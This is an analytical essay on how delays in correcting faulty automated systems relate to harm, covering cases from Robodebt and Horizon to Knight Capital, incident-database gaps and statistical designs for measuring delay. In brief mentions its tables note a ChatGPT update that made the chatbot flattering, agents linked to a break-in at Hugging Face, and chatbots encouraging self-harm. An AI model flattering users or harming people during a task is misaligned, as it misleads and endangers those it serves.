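| Case | Latent period | Correction delay | Time to repair | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None | 4 years 4 months | Unclear | A$746 million wrongly collected |
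| Horizon | Up to 6 years | About 13 years | Incomplete in 2026 | About 1,000 wrongful prosecutions |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Disputed | 2 years 7 months | No clear end | No reliable count |
| MiDAS | Unknown | Unknown, but the error lasted 22 months in all | 2 years for the review, over 8 for the settlement | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed |
| English exam grades | None | 4 days | 2 days | Nearly 40% of A-level grades lowered |
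| Amiodarone alert | 3 years 3 months | 1 day | – | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Race adjustment in kidney tests | Disputed | 2 years from the task force to the ban | 17 months | At least 51,061 years of waiting time lost |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 17 months | 135 days to the grounding, over a year to the correction | Impossible | 346 deaths |
| Flattering ChatGPT update | Up to 3 days | 2 to 5 days | – | Unknown |
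| Misdirected Claude requests | A few days | About a month | – | Up to 16% of one model's requests |
| OpenAI's agents | Unknown | 55 days | Unclear | A break-in at Hugging Face |
| Knight Capital | 5 days | About 2 hours | – | Over US$460 million lost |
| CrowdStrike | 5 months | 78 minutes to the withdrawal | 11 days for 99% of computers | 8.5 million computers affected |

Long delays are not obviously associated with great harm. Knight lost its money in about 45 minutes, while Robodebt took more than four years to collect the A$746 million that the government later refunded. Knight's losses mounted roughly 30,000 times as fast, even before converting the Australian dollars. When rates of harm differ this much between cases, the effect of delay is hard to see, even if every extra day adds to the harm.

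The harms also have no common unit, so nobody can calculate a correlation between delay and harm from the table. For example, nobody can say how many wrong fraud findings are as bad as one death. Even a common unit would not be enough, because of how these cases came to public attention.

### Which errors get investigated

Courts, inquiries and journalists pick out errors that did a lot of harm. Suppose four kinds of error are equally common and harm the following numbers of people in total.

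| | Harms 10 people a week | Harms 1,000 people a week |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected in 1 week | 10 | 1,000 |
| Corrected in 52 weeks | 520 | 52,000 |

On average, the slowly corrected errors harm 26,260 people and the quickly corrected ones harm 505, so slow correction multiplies the harm by 52. If nobody investigates errors that harmed fewer than 500 people, the average for the quickly corrected errors rises to 1,000, and slow correction seems to multiply the harm by only 26. If nobody investigates errors that harmed fewer than 5,000, the only known cases are large errors that were corrected slowly, with no quickly corrected ones to compare them with.

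Public inquiries probably leave out errors that lasted a long time but did little harm. For example, a benefits program that underpaid three people by £2 a week for five years would not prompt an inquiry. If many such errors exist, they are evidence that a long delay often does little harm.

Investigators also search harder for early warnings when the harm was great. Australia's Royal Commission found legal advice about Robodebt from 2014, but nobody would read five years of letters to date the first signal of a trivial error. More harmful errors will therefore tend to have earlier recorded signals, and so longer measured correction delays, even if delay did not affect the harm. For Robodebt alone, the choice of date can change the measured delay 75-fold.

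### When harm changes the delay

Comparing the total harm from different errors can hide the effect of delay, because an office may correct alarming errors sooner. Suppose one error harms 1,000 people a week and alarms everyone, so the office corrects it in two weeks, while another harms 50 people a week and lasts 40 weeks. Each harms 2,000 people, but one more week would have harmed another 1,000 people in the first case and another 50 in the second. Similarly, absurd reminders at the Boston hospital ended within days, while missing alerts went unnoticed for years.

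Harm can also lengthen the delay. In Australia, each new batch of debts made it more expensive to admit the error. In the British foot-and-mouth epidemic, slaughter teams slowed down as more infected farms waited. Comparing such cases would exaggerate the effect of delay, because the harm caused some of the delay.

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures, offers a larger sample. VOID (2022) had nearly 10,000 reports from close to 600 organisations and had begun to record each incident's severity. It found no correlation between severity and duration.

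Whether this finding counts against the claim that delay determines harm depends on what severity means. If it means how badly an outage affects users at any one moment, total harm is severity multiplied by duration, so a longer outage of the same severity still does more harm. If it means total impact, the finding is harder to reconcile with the claim, though companies could produce the same result by fixing their worst outages faster.

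### Errors that raise no alert

Bajaj's collection of AI failures points to the latent period as a rival explanation. Of its 50 incidents, 36 come from public sources such as court records, regulators' files and press reports. The other 14 are synthetic, each assembled from anonymised company failures, and Bajaj leaves them out of the main result. Of the public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no alert went off.

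| Kind of failure | Public incidents | With no alert | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: the tests or monitoring were themselves faulty | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |
| Model drift: the model's answers changed without the operator's knowledge | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Safety and compliance: for example, invented court cases in a legal brief | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Integration: faults in connecting a model to other software or documents | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
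| Infrastructure: faults in the servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |

Some of the medians may include synthetic incidents, but they still suggest why faster correction would help with some failures and hardly at all with others. Suppose engineers need 24 hours to correct any fault once they know of it. Halving that time would cut the total duration of a server fault noticed after two hours by 46%, but that of a faulty test unnoticed for 720 hours by less than 2%.

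The 24-hour figure is an assumption, because Bajaj recorded how long detection took but not correction. The data therefore cannot show which took longer in any incident, let alone which delay caused more harm.

The 53% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The five evaluation failures count as silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj assigned all the labels. An engineer at Meta rechecked 20 incidents and agreed on the kind of failure in every one, but that agreement doesn't cover whether an alert had gone off.

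The labels do not quite fit Bajaj's own definition either, under which a silent failure takes weeks or months to find. Eight of the 13 safety failures are labeled silent, but the median detection time for all 13 was 72 hours, so people must have found at least two of those eight within three days. Bajaj also describes the gap between infrastructure and evaluation failures as six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, but the medians differ by a factor of 360.

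The 36 incidents are not a random sample. Bajaj rated 81% of them critical or high in severity and acknowledges that minor failures rarely reach a court or a regulator. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing, so the share of silent failures among all failures could be higher or lower than in these incidents. Even if the sample were random, the true share could lie anywhere between about 37% and 68%.

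The lack of an alert also does not prove a long latent period. Bajaj describes Horizon's failures as undetected for years, but people at Fujitsu had evidence of false shortfalls by 2006, and most of the time after that was correction delay. In other incidents, a complaint may have sat unread for weeks before it counted as detection. Some of the 19 silent incidents probably had long latent periods and others had slow complaint handling, and these problems call for different remedies.

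### Why average repair times mislead

An organisation could test the claim on itself by correcting errors faster and seeing whether harm falls. It would first have to confirm that it had become faster, and average repair time is a poor measure of that because most incidents are short and a few are very long.

According to ITOps Times, the first VOID report, in 2021, covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations. InfoQ reports that 53% of the incidents ended within two hours. If a company has nine one-hour outages in a year and one that lasts 91 hours, its average is ten hours, though no outage lasted close to ten hours. If it has ten one-hour outages the next year, the average falls by 90% even if nobody has improved anything. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests checking whether a few long incidents account for most of the downtime. If they do, the average of past incidents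 is probably a poor guide to the true average.

Davidovič ran simulations for three companies to test whether average incident duration reveals a real improvement. Each run drew two groups of incidents and shortened every incident in one group by 10%. *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) quotes Davidovič's results, in which the shortened group's average was the same or longer in 38% of runs for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The average was at least 15 minutes shorter in 49%, 50% and 64% of runs, respectively.

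VOID's reports concluded that organisations should stop using such averages, or any other figures for time to repair. Benninghoff's *Measuring Incident Duration* also rejects the ordinary average but still supports timing incidents. It uses the geometric mean, which gives very long incidents less weight, and examines how many incidents are needed to detect a real improvement. In the simulated data, the median incident lasts 70 minutes and one in 20 lasts more than nine hours.

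| True reduction in duration | Incidents before and after, each | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data from before the change and 40 years from after it to reliably detect a 10% improvement. Eighty such companies could together record the same number of incidents in one year. A single company could detect a halving within two years.

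Davidovič thought about 500 incidents would be enough to detect a 10% improvement. Davidovič and Benninghoff probably disagree because they used different standards of proof. With 500 incidents in each of Benninghoff's groups, the improved group would look faster about 91% of the time, but the difference would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time.

Public bodies have far fewer errors from which to measure delays. If a benefits office discovered two faulty rules a year, and its correction delays varied as much as Benninghoff's outages, it would need roughly 25 years of data before a reform and another 25 after it to have an 80% chance of showing that the reform had halved the delays.

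When harmful events are rare, counting them is an unreliable way to tell whether a safeguard works. Benninghoff also simulated a large firm that has about one data breach every three years and then adopts a safeguard that cuts the rate by a quarter. The firm had fewer breaches in the five years after the change than in the five years before in 48% of runs, and more in 29%. If a firm sped up its corrections and saw no fall in harm, it would therefore learn very little about whether the faster corrections helped.

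### Dates that incident databases lack

Pooling cases from many organisations would help only if the records included the right dates. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases into a dataset of 9,001 AI incidents from 2016 to September 2026. They could establish when the harm began for 4,276 (48%) of the incidents.

In cases where Allmendinger and colleagues had both the date the harm began and the date in the database, the database date came a median of 117 days later, and the middle half of these gaps ran from 5 to 485 days. A researcher who treated the database date as the start would typically miss about four months of the error. The start dates are also rough, because Allmendinger and colleagues used 1 January when they knew only the year, which can make the gap look almost a year too long.

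The first sign of an error is harder to find because it is often in a company's own logs or complaints file. In one study, researchers matched 1,901 incidents to the reports that companies must file for US investors, and the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of those incidents. The researchers were examining whether companies had warned investors about each type of risk, so they did not need to record when anyone corrected the system.

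Some dates may be impossible to establish. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues give the Dutch childcare scandal as an example in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which draws on their experience of editing more than 750 incidents. Nobody outside the tax authority can say exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The end date is also unclear, because the authorities took many of the children into foster care and that harm continued after the accusations stopped.

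The amount of harm can be as uncertain as the dates. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two in 2024. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The harm would appear to have grown sixfold if measured by entries and at least 5,000-fold if measured by conversations, though much of the larger increase may reflect what companies and journalists chose to report.

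They also warn that databases built from news stories are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events than slow, widespread ones. Errors like the one at the invented benefits office are therefore among the most likely to be missing, and a shorter delay could matter most for these errors. Better records would give separate dates for the start, the first signal, containment, correction and repair, along with the number of people harmed each week.

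### Counting the harm after the first signal

Researchers can compare the earlier and later parts of a single case instead of comparing Knight with Robodebt. They count the harm after the first signal, then subtract the harm that would have occurred even if the institution had responded promptly. The system and the kind of harm stay the same, so differences between cases no longer matter.

All 157 deaths in the second 737 MAX crash can be attributed to delay, because the FAA could have grounded the aircraft within days of the first crash. But delay may not explain the 189 deaths in the first crash, which may itself have been the first sign of the error.

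For Robodebt, 81% of the reviews came after the problems became apparent at the beginning of 2017. If the government had then taken six months to check the law and stop the program, a generous allowance for caution, it could still have avoided about 767,000 reviews, two thirds of the program's total. This estimate assumes that the later reviews were spread evenly, and not all of the avoidable reviews led to a wrong debt. Horizon's figures are weaker because even the share of prosecutions after the first signal assumes that prosecutions were spread evenly over time.

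Bonačić Marinović and colleagues used this design to study six infectious diseases. It works well for these diseases because doctors know roughly how infectious a patient is on each day. For the hospital researchers in Boston, the number of alerts on a normal day was a comparable baseline.

Any count of the harm caused by delay depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. If Australia's welfare department had stopped income averaging in 2017, it might have replaced it with another bad method, and stopping earlier would have helped less. Researchers can at least report the count for several possible dates of the first signal, so readers can see whether the result depends on a disputed date.

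### Comparing sites that applied the same fix on different dates

Suppose two offices run the same faulty benefits program. Office A makes 200 wrong cuts a week and office B makes 300. Office A installs the correction in week 40, and its wrong cuts fall by 95%, to ten a week. Office B installs it in week 50 and continues to make 300 wrong cuts a week until then. If the correction would also have reduced office B's wrong cuts by 95%, the ten-week delay caused 2,850 wrong cuts there.

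Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* comparison because it compares the change at one office with the change at the other. Office B's larger size does not distort the result, and neither would a general fall in claims, as long as it affected both offices in proportion.

The kidney formula would allow this kind of study because Northwestern Medicine dropped the race adjustment almost nine months before the transplant network required it. Researchers could compare how quickly Black patients began to build up waiting time during those months at hospitals that dropped the adjustment early and at hospitals that waited. The national study of restored waiting time compared transplant rates for Black patients with those for everyone else. It tested whether restoring the time helped, but not how much more restoring it earlier would have helped. The estimates of what an earlier lockdown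 would have done in England come from changing the lockdown date in a model, so they depend on the model's assumptions about how the disease spreads.

Hospitals that change a formula early may also keep better records or have more staff, so their patients might have done better even without the early change. With security patches, attackers who can no longer break into patched organisations may also turn to unpatched ones, so the late sites suffer more than they would have if everyone had patched late.

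Comparisons between early and late recipients of a correction are fairest when chance decides who gets it first. A company that cannot update all its customers at once could choose the order at random, since some would have to wait anyway. Holding back a finished correction just to measure the harm would be much harder to justify.

Holidays may have caused chance differences in how long past errors went uncorrected. A complaint made just before a long holiday will probably wait longer than one made on an ordinary Monday, but there is little reason to expect the underlying error to be worse. If errors reported just before holidays did more harm on average, delay would be the most likely explanation. A few extra days would have only a small effect on the harm from most errors, so a study would need many errors, and many institutions would have to share records they now keep private.
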